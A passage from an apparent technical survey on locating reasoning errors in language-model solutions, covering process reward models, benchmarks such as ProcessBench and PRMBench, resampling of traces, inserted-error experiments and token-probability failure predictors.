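The Qwen team then combined the judge's labels with the rollout labels, keeping a solution only if both put the first error at the same step or both showed no error. About 40% of the 860,000 solutions met this condition. A PRM trained on these solutions did much better on ProcessBench than one trained on all the rollout labels. It did about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels, with less than half the data.

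Hard and soft rollout labels performed about equally on 3 million solutions before filtering, but hard labels were clearly better on the 1.5 million that remained afterward. A soft label of 0.4 on a sound step trains the PRM to treat the step as doubtful, when only the steps after it are in doubt. Results also got worse when a step needed more than one successful continuation to be labeled "correct".

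Zhang and colleagues used the filter for the PRMs they released, which averaged 73.5 on ProcessBench with 7 billion parameters and 78.3 with 72 billion. In best-of-8, they scored 67.6% and 69.3%, both better than majority voting. On average, they also located the error in more than half of the flawed positives. This is surprising because the filter should remove most flawed positives from the training data, since the judge marks an error in them while rollouts from the last step reach the right answer. Apparently the models learned to recognize faulty steps from cleaner examples and could then find such steps in solutions with right answers too.

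Diagnosis should treat a step's correctness and its value, the chance of success after it, as separate variables. Correctness depends on the problem and the preceding steps. Value also depends on the model that continues, so a stronger model can raise the value of an unchanged step. An engineer needs correctness to judge whether a derivation holds, while value helps predict whether a particular model will recover. Recording both can show where they diverge.

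### A test with inserted errors

ProcessBench collects mistakes that models made on their own, while PRMBench uses mistakes that were inserted deliberately. Song and colleagues built PRMBench by having GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, rewrite fully correct solutions from PRM800K so that each included a particular kind of error. The dataset has 6,216 problems and 83,456 step labels, with an average of 13.4 steps per solution.

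PRMBench has nine categories in three groups:

- *Simplicity* covers redundant steps and circular reasoning.
- *Soundness* covers false statements, contradictions between steps, rules applied outside their domain, and false claims stated with great confidence.
- *Sensitivity* covers missing conditions and subtly altered statements. It also includes different correct solutions to one problem, all of which the evaluated model should accept.

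These categories show which kinds of error a PRM misses, while a ProcessBench score cannot. But a redundant step counts as an error here even if it is true, so a PRM trained purely on correctness will lose points. The inserted errors are also imperfect. People who checked a tenth of the cases judged just over 92% of the changes correct and reasonable.

The main score, PRMScore, covers every step and not only the first error. *MedPRMBench* (2026), a medical version of the test, gives the formula:

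PRMScore = ½ × F1 for wrong steps + ½ × F1 for correct steps

Here F1 has its usual meaning, which for wrong steps is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged steps that are wrong) and recall (the share of wrong steps that the model flags). A ProcessBench score of 75 is therefore not comparable to a PRMScore of 75.

In Song and colleagues' 2025 test, the best models, o1-mini and an experimental version of Gemini 2.0, scored 68.8, while people scored 83.8. Many PRMs accepted far too many wrong steps. ReasonEval-7B, for example, accepted 95.5% of the correct steps but caught only 21.2% of the wrong ones.

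### Scores in 2026

Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) report in *GPRM* that their 14-billion-parameter model has a PRMScore of 74.6, the highest in a comparison from November 2026. That is nine points below the human score. One stage of the model's training used PRM800K, which is also the source of PRMBench's solutions. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* excludes models trained on PRM800K from PRMBench because of this overlap. The overlap probably matters little here, because a smaller version of the model scored 72.9 before that stage and 73.9 after it. On the medical version of PRMBench, the leading general model, GPT-5.4, scored 75.4.

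On ProcessBench, the same GPRM model averages 75.8, below Fan and colleagues' evaluator (85.2) and GPT-5.4 (79.4) in their test. Yet the top score in the November comparison is 87.9, from o1-mini, a 2024 model. Since o1-mini is unlikely to be better at mathematics than GPT-5.4, differences in prompts and test conditions probably account for several points of the gap. None of these comparisons includes the strongest models of late 2026.

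GPRM judges each step after reading the whole trace, including the steps that follow. When the researchers withheld the later steps, 37.6% of the verdicts named the wrong step as the first error. Including them reduced this to 15.7%, largely because an exploratory detour can look like a mistake until a later step uses it. The method suits diagnosis, where the trace is already complete, but during a search, a program would have to finish each candidate solution before GPRM could judge it. On a test with agents rather than mathematics, GPRM found the earliest error in 54% of failed runs, compared with 45% for the best method built on GPT-4.1.

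A model's score on the older benchmark, even a low one, can also come partly from where errors tend to occur. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) calculated that a method using only a step's position, without reading it, could locate 19% of the errors in faulty ProcessBench solutions on GSM8K and 23% on Omni-MATH. Qwen2.5-7B, a small judge, located 52% and 33% in samples of 200. It was evidently reading the steps, but on the hardest problems, those from Omni-MATH, its advantage over position alone was only about ten points.

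*Hard2Verify* is a better guide to current judges because it uses solutions by frontier models. The larger Qwen PRM scored 78.3 on ProcessBench but 37.3 on *Hard2Verify* for the same task of finding the first error. *Reasoning Jury* tested general models on labelling every step, using a balanced F1 that combines the share of wrong steps caught with the share of correct steps accepted. GPT-5.4 scored 83.9, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 69.5. Of the steps Opus 4.6 flagged, 81.7% were wrong, but it missed more than a third of all wrong steps.

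Several judges together can catch errors that one misses. Three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open model, judged each trace independently and then agreed on a joint verdict. A single copy did worse than Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the three together beat both by up to 12 points, at 8–16% of the cost of running Opus 4.6. The test had only 200 solutions, so small differences between judges mean little.

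### Where an error starts and where it shows

The first step that looks wrong may be the result of an earlier mistake. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a model has to calculate how many years passed between the launch of the Hubble Space Telescope and 2025. It gives the launch year as 1992 instead of 1990, then subtracts 1992 from 2025. The subtraction is correct, so a reader who doesn't know the launch date notices nothing until the answer, 33, differs from the key. Because Chen and colleagues' program links each sentence to its premises, a user can trace the wrong answer back to the date.

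Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, base a procedure on this difference between an error's origin and its symptom. A conventional checker tests whether each step follows from the problem and the earlier steps, and reports the first one that doesn't. Their method, PRO, also tests whether each step is a valid basis for the next. If a step passes the first test but fails the second, there is an error nearby, but it is not yet clear which side of the transition it is on.

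PRO then proceeds as follows:

1. It splits the two steps around a suspicious transition into smaller units and checks them again, since the conflict may come only from a coarse division.
2. It takes the earliest conflict that remains as the point where the error shows.
3. A language model proposes up to five steps where the error may have started.
4. For each candidate, the model rewrites the step, leaving everything before it unchanged, and repeats both checks.
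5. The model compares the candidates, including whether each repair removed the inconsistency, and names the origin.

Wang and colleagues prove that the two checks together raise an alarm no later than the forward check alone, and sometimes earlier. The "no later" part is true by definition, since adding a check can only add alarms. The proof assumes perfect checks and doesn't cover whether the method's final step finds the true origin of the error, so the evidence for the method has to come from its experiments.

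Looking backwards helps more when more steps can separate an error from its first visible sign. The clearest evidence comes from an artificial arithmetic task with adjustable reasoning depth. At depth 2, PRO, which looks backwards, scored 98.4% and a forward-only method scored 99.4%. At depth 8, both did much worse, but PRO scored 56.5% and the forward-only method 46.6%.

The GSM8K solutions in ProcessBench have only about five steps. On these, PRO located 0 to 6 percentage points more of the first errors than the forward-only method, depending on the underlying model, but its F1 was slightly lower with one of the four models. On medical reasoning, it located 8 to 15 points more of the errors but also wrongly rejected more sound traces with every model. Removing the comparison of candidates in steps 3 to 5 reduced the share of errors located on GSM8K from 68.1% to 44.9%. The researchers did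 not remove the rewriting alone, so its own contribution is unknown.

It makes sense for a diagnostic record to include both the step where a check first failed and the step that best explains the failure. The distance between them indicates how far back a reviewer has to read.

### Step labels from final answers alone

Rollouts infer step labels from answers but require many continuations per step. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) trains a process reward model (PRM) directly on the answer labels. The method assumes that a solution is wrong exactly when at least one step is wrong. For each step t, the PRM estimates the probability p_t that an error has occurred by that step. Training combines these estimates into one prediction for the whole solution and compares it with the answer label.

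The obvious way to combine them is to take the highest. But the last estimate covers the complete solution, so it is enough to predict the label. In practice, the PRM learned to judge only at the end and gave the same meaningless value everywhere else. Jia and colleagues therefore use a weighted average that favours high estimates without ignoring the rest:

prediction = Σ w_t × p_t, where w_t = e^(p_t/α) ÷ Σ e^(p_j/α)

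With estimates of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, the prediction is 0.52 for α = 1 and 0.87 for α = 0.2. A smaller α moves the prediction closer to the maximum, and a larger α moves it closer to the plain average.

This method reached an average F1 of 40.2 on ProcessBench using the Math-Shepherd solutions with only their answer labels, compared with 27.8 for a PRM trained on rollout labels for the same solutions. The researchers chose α on the MATH part of ProcessBench, but the method still scored higher when that part was excluded (37.3 against 26.7). *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026), which rewards steps that move a model towards the known answer, also reports better results than rollout labels.

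Both results are far below the 56.5 that Zhang and colleagues got from human labels with the same starting model. Flawed positives may explain much of the gap, since the method treats every step as correct when the final answer is right. In another experiment, Jia and colleagues used human step labels to label whole solutions, counting a solution as correct only if all its steps were. A PRM trained on these solution labels nearly matched one trained on the step labels themselves. Reliable labels for whether a solution contains an error may therefore be almost as useful for training as labels that show where the error is.

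A model's existing knowledge can also replace labels, as it probably did in part for Fan and colleagues' evaluator. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* trains a PRM without any correctness labels. The PRM scores 8 to 14 points higher than a language-model judge, depending on the part of ProcessBench.

The assumption that one wrong step spoils a solution fails when a model corrects itself. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, therefore estimate two probabilities for each step: that it breaks a valid line of reasoning, and that it repairs an invalid one. The chance that the reasoning is valid after a step is then

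(valid before × (1 − break)) + (invalid before × repair)

Suppose the reasoning has a 0.9 chance of being correct before a step, and the step has a 0.2 probability of breaking correct reasoning and a 0.1 probability of repairing incorrect reasoning. The chance that the reasoning is correct after the step is then 0.73. Because each value depends on the one before it, a label on the final answer can change the estimates for earlier steps.

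This model scored 56.2 on ProcessBench with answer labels alone, 58.3 with only a fifth of PRM800K's step labels, and 65.8 with both, so the two kinds of label contain partly different information. A language model had already filtered doubtful cases out of the answer-label dataset, so 56.2 is a generous estimate of what a model can learn from answer labels alone. Leaving out repair lowered the combined score by only 1.3 points, but ProcessBench tests only whether a model finds the first error, not whether it recognizes that a later step fixed it.

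## Resampling a solution from an intermediate point

Steps that read alike can differ greatly in their effect on the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a model's solution to a competition geometry problem. The model writes that it may have made an error in the setup and should check again, but this step does not change the chance of reaching its eventual answer. About 85 steps later, it writes that the error may be in the coordinates of point A. This step uncovers a sign error and raises that chance from about 52% to 94%.

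Resampling measures how a step affects the model's chance of reaching the correct answer, without judging the step's wording. A program cuts the trace just before the step, has the model write N continuations (rollouts) from there, and checks only their final answers. It then does the same from just after the step. The share of successful rollouts estimates the step value at each cut, and the difference between the two shares estimates the step's advantage, or change in value.

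Each set of rollouts starts from a cut between two steps, so it can be used to assess both the step before the cut and the step after it. "Success" usually means reaching the right answer, but it can also mean reaching the answer the original trace gave. Du and colleagues mostly use the second meaning, which can show where a model became committed to a wrong answer.

### Sampling error and cost

If the true success rate is p, an estimate from N rollouts has a standard error of √(p(1 − p) ÷ N). With 100 rollouts and a rate near 50%, the standard error is 5 percentage points. The difference between two such estimates has a standard error of √2 × 5, or about 7 points, so only jumps of at least about 14 points, or two standard errors, can be distinguished from sampling noise. The standard errors are smaller when the rate is near 0% or 100%.

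The traces in *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. A rollout from a random point generates about half a trace on average, so running 100 rollouts at every sentence takes 100 × 144 × 4,208 ÷ 2, or about 30 million tokens, which is 7,200 times the length of the trace itself.

| Rollouts per cut | Standard error of one value | Standard error of a change | Change that stands out | Tokens for a 144-sentence trace |
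|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 17.7 points | 25 points | 50 points | 2.4 million |
| 50 | 7.1 points | 10 points | 20 points | 15 million |
| 100 | 5 points | 7.1 points | 14 points | 30 million |
| 400 | 2.5 points | 3.5 points | 7 points | 121 million |

Even the 14-point rule is too lenient for a whole trace. Testing 144 changes at the usual 5% level would produce about seven false alarms in a trace with no real changes. A single estimate that is too high by chance also creates a false rise followed by a false fall.

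Du and colleagues therefore look for lasting changes. Their program divides the sequence of values into flat stretches and marks a step as consequential only if there is at least a 95% probability that the levels before and after it differ by more than 10 points. Because they pooled the rollouts within each stretch, they could use only 50 per cut. In solutions by Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, about 2% of steps were consequential. Most traces therefore don't need analysis at every sentence. Sampling at 15 evenly spaced points, with 100 rollouts each, would take about 3 million tokens and show which stretch to examine more closely.

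### Planning and computation in *Thought Anchors*

Bogdan and colleagues ran R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a reasoning model, on 1,000 MATH problems. They chose ten that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time, because resampling shows little when a model always or never succeeds. For each problem they took one correct and one incorrect trace and sampled 100 rollouts per sentence. A language model sorted the sentences into eight types, including planning, recalling facts, computing, checking, and expressing doubt or backtracking.

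They compared two measures of a sentence's importance. For the first, they interrupted the model at each sentence and made it state a final answer immediately, 100 times. For the second, they let it continue reasoning. Both measures compare the whole distribution of answers, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(a) × ln(P(a) ÷ Q(a))

Here P(a) and Q(a) are the shares of samples with answer a. D is zero if the distributions are identical. If answers split 80 to 20 in P and 40 to 60 in Q, it is 0.33. For a sentence S, the two measures are then:

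forced-answer importance = D(forced answers before S ‖ forced answers after S)

counterfactual importance = D(final answers with a different sentence in place of S ‖ final answers with S)

The second formula leaves out rollouts whose next sentence means much the same as S. Suppose 80 of 100 rollouts produce such a sentence, and the model succeeds 90% of the time after it and 30% of the time after any other. The success rate before S is then 78%, so S seems to add only 12 points, although replacing it with a sentence that means something different would lower the success rate by 60. Filtering reveals the larger effect but leaves only 20 rollouts to estimate it. Bogdan and colleagues warn that the estimate varies a lot when few rollouts differ, for example fewer than ten.

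Forced answers changed most at computations, while counterfactual importance was highest for planning and for doubt or backtracking. In one trace that illustrates the difference, the problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasons that five digits of four bits each make 20 bits, which is wrong because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three. The success rate declines over sentences 6 to 12. In sentence 13 the model proposes converting the number to decimal first, and the rate rises sharply. The model then computes 419,430, which lies between 2¹⁸ and 2¹⁹, and arrives at 19 bits.

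Forcing an answer right after sentence 13, where the model decides to convert the number, misses the sentence's importance because the forced answers can change only once the results of the conversion are in the text. Rollouts from sentence 13 include the conversion, so their final answers reflect its result. By the time the model multiplies 6 by 65,536, nearly every rollout would do the same multiplication, so adding that line hardly changes the final answers. Resampling therefore assigns importance to the decision to convert rather than to the arithmetic that follows from it. The paper prints five alternatives to sentence 13, and the two that led to the right answer also proposed converting the number, one of them explicitly to decimal.

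Rollouts can also show how much sentence S affects whether a later sentence appears. The effect is the probability that the later sentence appears, in substance, when S stays, minus the probability when a different sentence replaces S. In a wrong solution to a problem about page numbers, the model remarks that a difference of 89 seems quite large. This remark raised the probability that the model would recheck its steps by 32 percentage points. This helps identify what triggers a check, even when the check doesn't find the error.

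A second model, with 8 billion parameters, showed a similar pattern, but ten problems of medium difficulty are a narrow basis for general claims about sentence types. Du and colleagues also found that steps expressing doubt were often consequential, but in correct solutions by Qwen3-1.7B with its long reasoning mode on, computation was the other leading type. This difference may arise because their steps were paragraphs and their measure did not filter out similar alternatives. Model size may also matter, since a small model can easily fail at a calculation that a larger one completes every time.

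Du and colleagues also object to the divergence as a measure because it does not show whether a step moved the model towards or away from the right answer, and it can be large when rollouts merely switch from one wrong answer to another. The change in value avoids both problems.

### Rises, falls and lucky guesses

Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues at Apple (2026) plotted step values over whole traces in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*. They call the value of a partial trace its "potential" and estimate it from 128 rollouts.

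The value before a step is the average of the values after the steps the model might write next, so on average a step cannot change the value. Bachmann and colleagues prove that the average value never falls among traces that end correctly. For example, suppose the next step is equally likely to move the value from 0.5 to 0.8 or to 0.2. Then 80% of the successful traces took the better step, and the average value across all successful traces rises to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

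Individual traces are much less orderly. For each model, the table covers correct solutions to AIME 2024 problems that the model solved only some of the time. Each trace is cut into 20 chunks. A large drop is a fall of at least 30 points over any distance, and a sudden jump is a rise of at least 40 points across one chunk. In a late spike, the value is still below 5% just before the end. A steady curve never falls by more than 10 points between neighbouring cuts.

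| Model | Large drop | Sudden jump | Late spike | Steady |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5% | 40% | 20% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.5% | 62% | 14% | 42% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33% | 46% | 6% | 15% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 40% | 37% | 5% | 17% |
| Qwen3-0.6B (reasoning) | 41% | 55% | 10% | 15% |
| Qwen3-32B (reasoning) | 18% | 36% | 0% | 36% |

The jumps and large drops are far beyond sampling error. The last column is less reliable because, with 128 rollouts, a curve that is really flat at 50% would more often than not fail the 10-point test somewhere by chance. Bachmann and colleagues also conclude that reasoning models have more large drops, but both Llama models, which are not reasoning models, have more of them than Qwen3-32B.

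Some jumps occur where a person would expect them, such as when Qwen2.5-7B identifies that a problem is symmetric in two variables, but others are surprising. In a problem about a walk with a coffee stop, the value rose only slightly when a small Qwen model set up two equations and solved them for the walking speed. It rose more when the model substituted the speed to find the length of the stop, a routine step for a person that this model apparently often gets wrong.

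A correct step can also lower the value. In another solution, the model applied a standard inequality to a minimization problem. The inequality is valid, but the bound it gives is too low to be the minimum, and most rollouts from that point ended in wrong answers. A program that treats every fall in value as an error would flag this step, even though a correctness checker should pass it.

Most of the late spikes were lucky guesses. In one trace, Qwen3-0.6B reasoned at length while the value stayed near zero, then gave the correct answer, 80, and wrote that its reasoning did not support that answer. Resampling can therefore find some flawed positives without anyone reading the reasoning. It would miss the manatee trace, which uses a wrong input, because the value there stays high.

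Reasoning may be necessary even when the curve is flat. Du and colleagues give the example of a strong model that has to work out each part of a logical expression. If it does so reliably in every rollout, no single step changes the value. They overlook this when summarizing another result. With the long reasoning mode on, the share of Qwen3-1.7B's responses whose value stayed above 50% throughout rose from 24% to 61%, and they describe such problems as effectively solved before the response begins. But the rollouts used to measure the starting value include reasoning, so a high value shows only that the model will probably succeed. Showing that it could succeed without reasoning would require a forced answer.

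### Cheaper substitutes for rollouts

Bogdan and colleagues compared resampling with two measures based on attention, the mechanism by which a Transformer weights earlier tokens when it processes a new one. The first is how much attention a sentence receives from later sentences, counting only the parts of the model that focus on a few sentences. For the second, they blocked all attention to a sentence and recorded how much the probabilities of later tokens changed. The average rank correlations between these measures and the effects on later sentences measured by resampling were 0.22 and 0.20, respectively, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation.

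These correlations were positive in at least 18 of the 20 traces, so the measures partly agree. But they are too weak for attention to replace rollouts in identifying a particular trace's important sentences. Self-checking sentences, for instance, attracted a lot of attention but had fairly low counterfactual importance. Blocking attention isolates a sentence's direct effect while resampling captures its total effect, and this difference lowers the correlations, as does sampling noise. The agreement is some evidence that resampling measures more than noise, but an engineer could reach different conclusions about a trace depending on which measure they used.

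Language models that read a solution do not predict the results of resampling well either. Du and colleagues asked models to rate how much each step changed the chance of the final answer, and also trained models for the task. In wrong solutions, 55–60% of the steps that the trained models ranked in the top 0.5% were consequential, which was about the most that noise in the rollouts allowed. In correct solutions, the figure was only 8–16%, although up to 72% was possible. The success on wrong solutions may be partly superficial, because the consequential step is often the one that states the answer.

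A third alternative is to train a model to predict the correct answer from a partial trace. Ton, Taufiq and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs through Information Theory*, define the information gain of step j as the improvement in this prediction:

information gain = average of ln p(correct answer | steps up to j) − average of ln p(correct answer | steps up to j − 1)

The averages are taken over many problems, so the result describes a type of step, such as multiplication. Without the averaging, the same difference can be used to score one step in a single trace. If a step doubles the probability of the correct answer, its gain is ln 2, or about 0.69.

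Information gain can find errors where low step values mislead. Ton and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B two numbers x and y and asked for 3x, then 2y, then 3x + 2y. The model got 80%, 98% and 42% of these right. The last step failed mainly when one number was large and the other small, so the numbers in the question largely determined whether the model would fail. Only about 6% of rollouts succeeded after either of the first two steps, and a rule that flags low values wrongly flagged 86% of the sound steps. Information gain was 0.67, 0.24 and 0.03 for the three steps, which correctly points to the addition. When used to judge individual steps, it wrongly flagged only 2% of the sound ones but missed about half of the faulty ones.

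On PRM800K, steps that people had marked as correct had an average gain of 0.168, compared with 0.058 for wrong steps and −0.011 for neutral steps. The positive figure for wrong steps fits poorly with the theory behind the method, which predicts that a failed step adds no information. On equal numbers of right and wrong steps, the method classified 74% correctly, compared with 69% for an outcome reward model. The method measures what a separately trained predictor can learn from the trace, which may differ from how the model that wrote the trace uses it.

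### Inserting wrong and reworded steps

Rollouts show what happens when a model replaces a step with one of its own alternatives. To see how it handles a particular error, researchers have to insert that error. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) edited the traces of nine open reasoning models with up to 32 billion parameters. They made seven kinds of edit, including a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact, random characters, a paragraph from Wikipedia and a paraphrase. They made each kind at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through the trace. Each model then continued each of its own edited traces eight times.

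The models usually recovered, and on most problems at least five of the eight continuations were right. Larger models recovered better, and early edits did more harm. In one case, the inserted text stated a false rule about multiplying two-digit numbers by 9, and the continuation immediately rejected the rule and returned to the problem. An obviously wrong step can therefore leave the value almost unchanged. But the mathematics test used 600 problems that all nine models had already solved, so it doesn't show how well models recover near the limit of their ability.

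Recovery often takes extra reasoning that the final answer does not show. A wrong step lengthened traces by an average of 9–32% in eight of the nine models and by 390% in the other. Irrelevant Wikipedia text lengthened them by 53% to 665%. Recording the length of each rollout along with its answer would measure this extra reasoning without requiring more rollouts.

Paraphrasing reduced accuracy more consistently than any other edit, although it was meant to preserve the content. Von Recum and colleagues attribute this to a loss of doubt. About 15% of sentences in unedited traces expressed doubt about the preceding reasoning, compared with under 8% after a paraphrase. Seven of the nine models also wrote shorter traces after a paraphrase. However, the paraphrase rewrote the whole trace up to the resampling point, while the other edits changed or added a single step, so the comparison does not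 show that rewording one step is worse than getting it wrong.

They also tested the role of doubt directly on logic problems by adding the word "Wait" after the edit. When the edit was the start of an unrelated trace, inserted at the 10% mark, this raised the share of problems with mostly correct continuations by 20.5 percentage points. When the edit was a wrong step, the gain was below one point at every position. Prompting doubt seems to help a model return to the problem more than it helps the model correct a specific error.

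Redundancy also hides the importance of single steps. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) intervened on one step at a time, for example by deleting it, and found little effect even for important steps, because the model could recover the answer from the rest of the trace. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* replaced a step with a corrupted one and resampled everything after it. A step therefore scores low if the model can compensate for its loss. Removing low-scoring steps raised the average score of the remaining steps from 0.41 to 0.88, though only on ten questions.

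Cutting off everything after the corrupted step prevents this recovery. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, do this and measure how much of the model's confidence in the right answer disappears:

loss (%) = 100 × (margin with the clean trace − margin with the corrupted trace) ÷ |margin with the clean trace|

The margin is the model's score for the correct answer minus its score for the best alternative, adjusted so that different models are comparable. On GSM8K, two models lost over 96% of this margin when a step was corrupted. On a logic test, Gemma-2-9B answered 99% of problems correctly, but corrupting a step increased its margin by 52.5%, so it evidently did not rely on those steps to answer correctly.

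Ye and colleagues also report that corruption matters most 70–85% of the way through a trace, and that later steps contribute little. Findings about position need care. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) corrupted the last third of GSM8K solutions and had Qwen2.5-3B answer from the result. Accuracy fell by 76 points when the solutions ended with a line stating the answer. When Garcia removed only that line, accuracy fell by 4 points, from 96% to 92%, so the standard test had mainly measured whether the model copied the stated answer.

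When sound reasoning ended with a wrong answer line, models with about 7 billion parameters nearly always gave the wrong answer, while a 32-billion-parameter model did so only about 1% of the time. Garcia recommends three controls: asking the question without any trace, recording where the answer appears in the text, and corrupting every part of the trace instead of only one.

### Continuing with a different model

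Von Recum and colleagues tested how much a step's value depends on the model that continues from it. They edited traces at the 30% mark and had another model continue. QwQ-32B reached the right answer in most of its continuations on 97–99% of the problems, whichever model had written the beginning. R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B did so on 65–67%, and starting from the much stronger QwQ-32B's beginning raised its rate by only two percentage points.

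On harder problems, a better beginning helps much more. Bachmann and colleagues gave Qwen3-0.6B partial traces by Qwen3-32B on AIME 2025. The first 20% of a trace was enough to improve the smaller model's accuracy substantially, including on problems it had not solved before. Traces by GPT-OSS-20B, which is from a different model family, also helped, though less. Bachmann and colleagues take this as evidence that the smaller model can use the stronger model's insights. Some partial traces may already have contained the answer, since Belkhiter and colleagues found that correct answers tend to appear within the first third of a trace.

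The benefit also depends on whether the receiving model can continue reasoning. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026) found that partial traces often helped more when it could than when it had to answer immediately. On AIME problems and logic puzzles, immediate answers stayed poor until late in the trace. On MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, receivers that could reason freely did well even without a partial trace, so a trace could add little.

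Rollouts used to diagnose a model should therefore come from that model, with the same sampling settings. Bachmann and colleagues also subtracted the length of the partial trace from the token limit, so that later cuts would not give the model more room to reason. Du and colleagues criticize Math-Shepherd for completing solutions with a different model, because values need not carry over from one model to another. Rollouts from a stronger model can be a useful addition. If they succeed from a point where the original model's rollouts fail, the partial solution can still lead to the right answer, and the original model's difficulty lies at least partly in the remaining steps.

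## Token probabilities and internal activations as signs of error

Rollouts take a lot of compute, but a program can record a model's next-token probabilities and activations (the internal values that each layer of the network passes to the next) from a single run. Researchers have used both to predict whether a solution will end in a wrong answer. Some of these predictors score very high, but a predictor can score well just by detecting which problems are hard.

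### Entropy and margin

Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread over the possible next tokens. Margin is the gap between the two most likely ones:

entropy = −Σ p_i × ln p_i

margin = highest probability − second-highest probability

In the last step of the manatee problem, the model has to write the result of 21 × 16 modulo 23, which is 14. Here are two invented sets of probabilities for that token:

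| | "14" | "15" | "13" | Entropy | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident model | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.91 |
| Uncertain model | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.86 | 0.05 |

The uncertain model writes a wrong result half the time, usually the 15 from the slip trace. But a result with low entropy can also be wrong. A model that gave "15" a probability of 0.95 would have the same entropy and margin as the confident model in the table. High entropy can be harmless, for instance when the model is choosing between "so" and "therefore".

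### Committed failures and persistent uncertainty

*How Language Models Fail* (Thoria, Jafari and colleagues at Stanford, 2026) tested how much of a trace a program needs to predict failure. Each model answered each question once. At every token, the researchers recorded the entropy, the margin and three similar measures. They took the average and maximum of each measure over the first 128 tokens, the first 256, and so on up to 2,048, and over the whole trace. For each length, a simple classifier used the resulting ten numbers to predict whether the answer was wrong.

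They scored the predictions by PR-AUC, the area under the curve that plots precision against recall. Random guessing scores about the failure rate, and perfect prediction scores 1. The researchers describe two patterns:

- In a *committed failure*, the model settles on a wrong approach early. The first part of the trace predicts failure best, and adding later tokens makes the prediction worse. For Gemma4-31B on coding problems, PR-AUC was 0.43 with the first 256 tokens and 0.37 with the whole trace.
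- Under *persistent uncertainty*, the model never settles, and the whole trace predicts failure best. For Llama-3.1-8B on MATH problems, PR-AUC rose from 0.76 with 128 tokens to 0.82 with the whole trace.

Thoria and colleagues classified 14 of 23 model-dataset combinations as committed and 9 as persistent, and they report that their predictions held in 20 of the 23. Four of the 23 are difficulty levels of a single combination, Gemma4-31B on MATH. If those four are counted as one, the predictions held in 17 of 20.

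This is weaker support than it seems, because the researchers assigned the classes using the same comparison they then tested. A combination counted as committed only if some early window beat the whole trace, so all 14 committed cases were bound to pass. Even if the amount of text made no difference, the best of several noisy windows would often beat the whole trace by chance. The early window's average advantage in the committed group was also small, at 0.013. Better evidence comes from the few combinations, such as Gemma4-31B on coding, where the confidence interval for the advantage excluded zero.

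Failing solutions tend to be longer, which complicates the comparison. The researchers controlled for this by removing everything after the final answer before computing the measures. One application used the measures to decide which questions could safely skip majority voting. With the control, a program could skip the 20% of questions on which Gemma4-31B was most confident without missing any of the 20 questions that majority voting got wrong, whereas it missed 7 of them without the control. But the control doesn't remove differences in length before the answer. The maximum entropy over 2,000 tokens, for example, is likely to be higher than over 500 even if the model is equally confident throughout.

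Thoria and colleagues left out combinations with a failure rate below 15% or above 60% if the measures also barely predicted failure. They also left out all four combinations on a law-school admission test, and any combination with fewer than about ten failures after removing the text that follows the answer. The first rule makes some statistical sense, since scores based on few failures are unstable. But it excludes combinations partly because the measures did poorly on them, so the 23 combinations cannot show how often the method works on a new model or task.

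### Why repeated sampling can miss a failure

Majority voting also gives a measure of confidence, the share of samples that agree on an answer. Thoria and colleagues argue that this measure misses committed failures. If a model misreads a question the same way every time, all 15 samples may agree on the same wrong answer, and the high agreement looks like certainty. The measure does detect uncertainty, because an uncertain model tends to give different answers.

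Their own data do not show that this blind spot is common. They sampled 15 answers per question from three models on GPQA-Diamond, the multiple-choice science test. Agreement among these answers predicted failure far better than the token measures from a single trace (PR-AUC of about 0.78 versus 0.42). This held for Gemma4-31B, which they had classified as committed on that test. Combining the two raised PR-AUC by 0.026 to 0.045, but each gain could be due to chance.

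The word "committed" also implies more than the experiment measured. Early tokens can be the best predictors of failure in a group of traces even if the model could still have recovered in every one of them. Rollouts from the supposed commitment point would test this directly, because nearly all of them should end in wrong answers if the model could no longer recover.

### Mathematics and medicine

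Token probabilities seem to be much more informative in mathematics than in medicine. In *EvalQReason*, Freja, Catak and colleagues (2026) averaged the next-token probabilities over each step and measured how far this average shifted from one step to the next. They used 7-billion-parameter models on MATH, AIME and MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical board exam questions.

They report their results as AUROC, which *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) defines as the chance that a predictor scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen incorrect one. Chance level is 0.5, and perfect ranking is 1. If two correct answers score 0.9 and 0.6 and two incorrect ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the correct answer scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

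Predictors based on summary statistics of the shifts reached an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.82 on MATH, but only 0.56 to 0.67 on MedQA. In mathematics, the shifts were usually smaller and steadier in correct solutions, while in medicine the curves for correct and incorrect answers nearly coincided. Neural networks that read the whole sequence of shifts did better in mathematics, with an AUROC of up to 0.97. The 0.97 was for AIME solutions by Qwen2.5-7B. Only 33 of those solutions were correct, so the test portion can have contained only a few correct ones.

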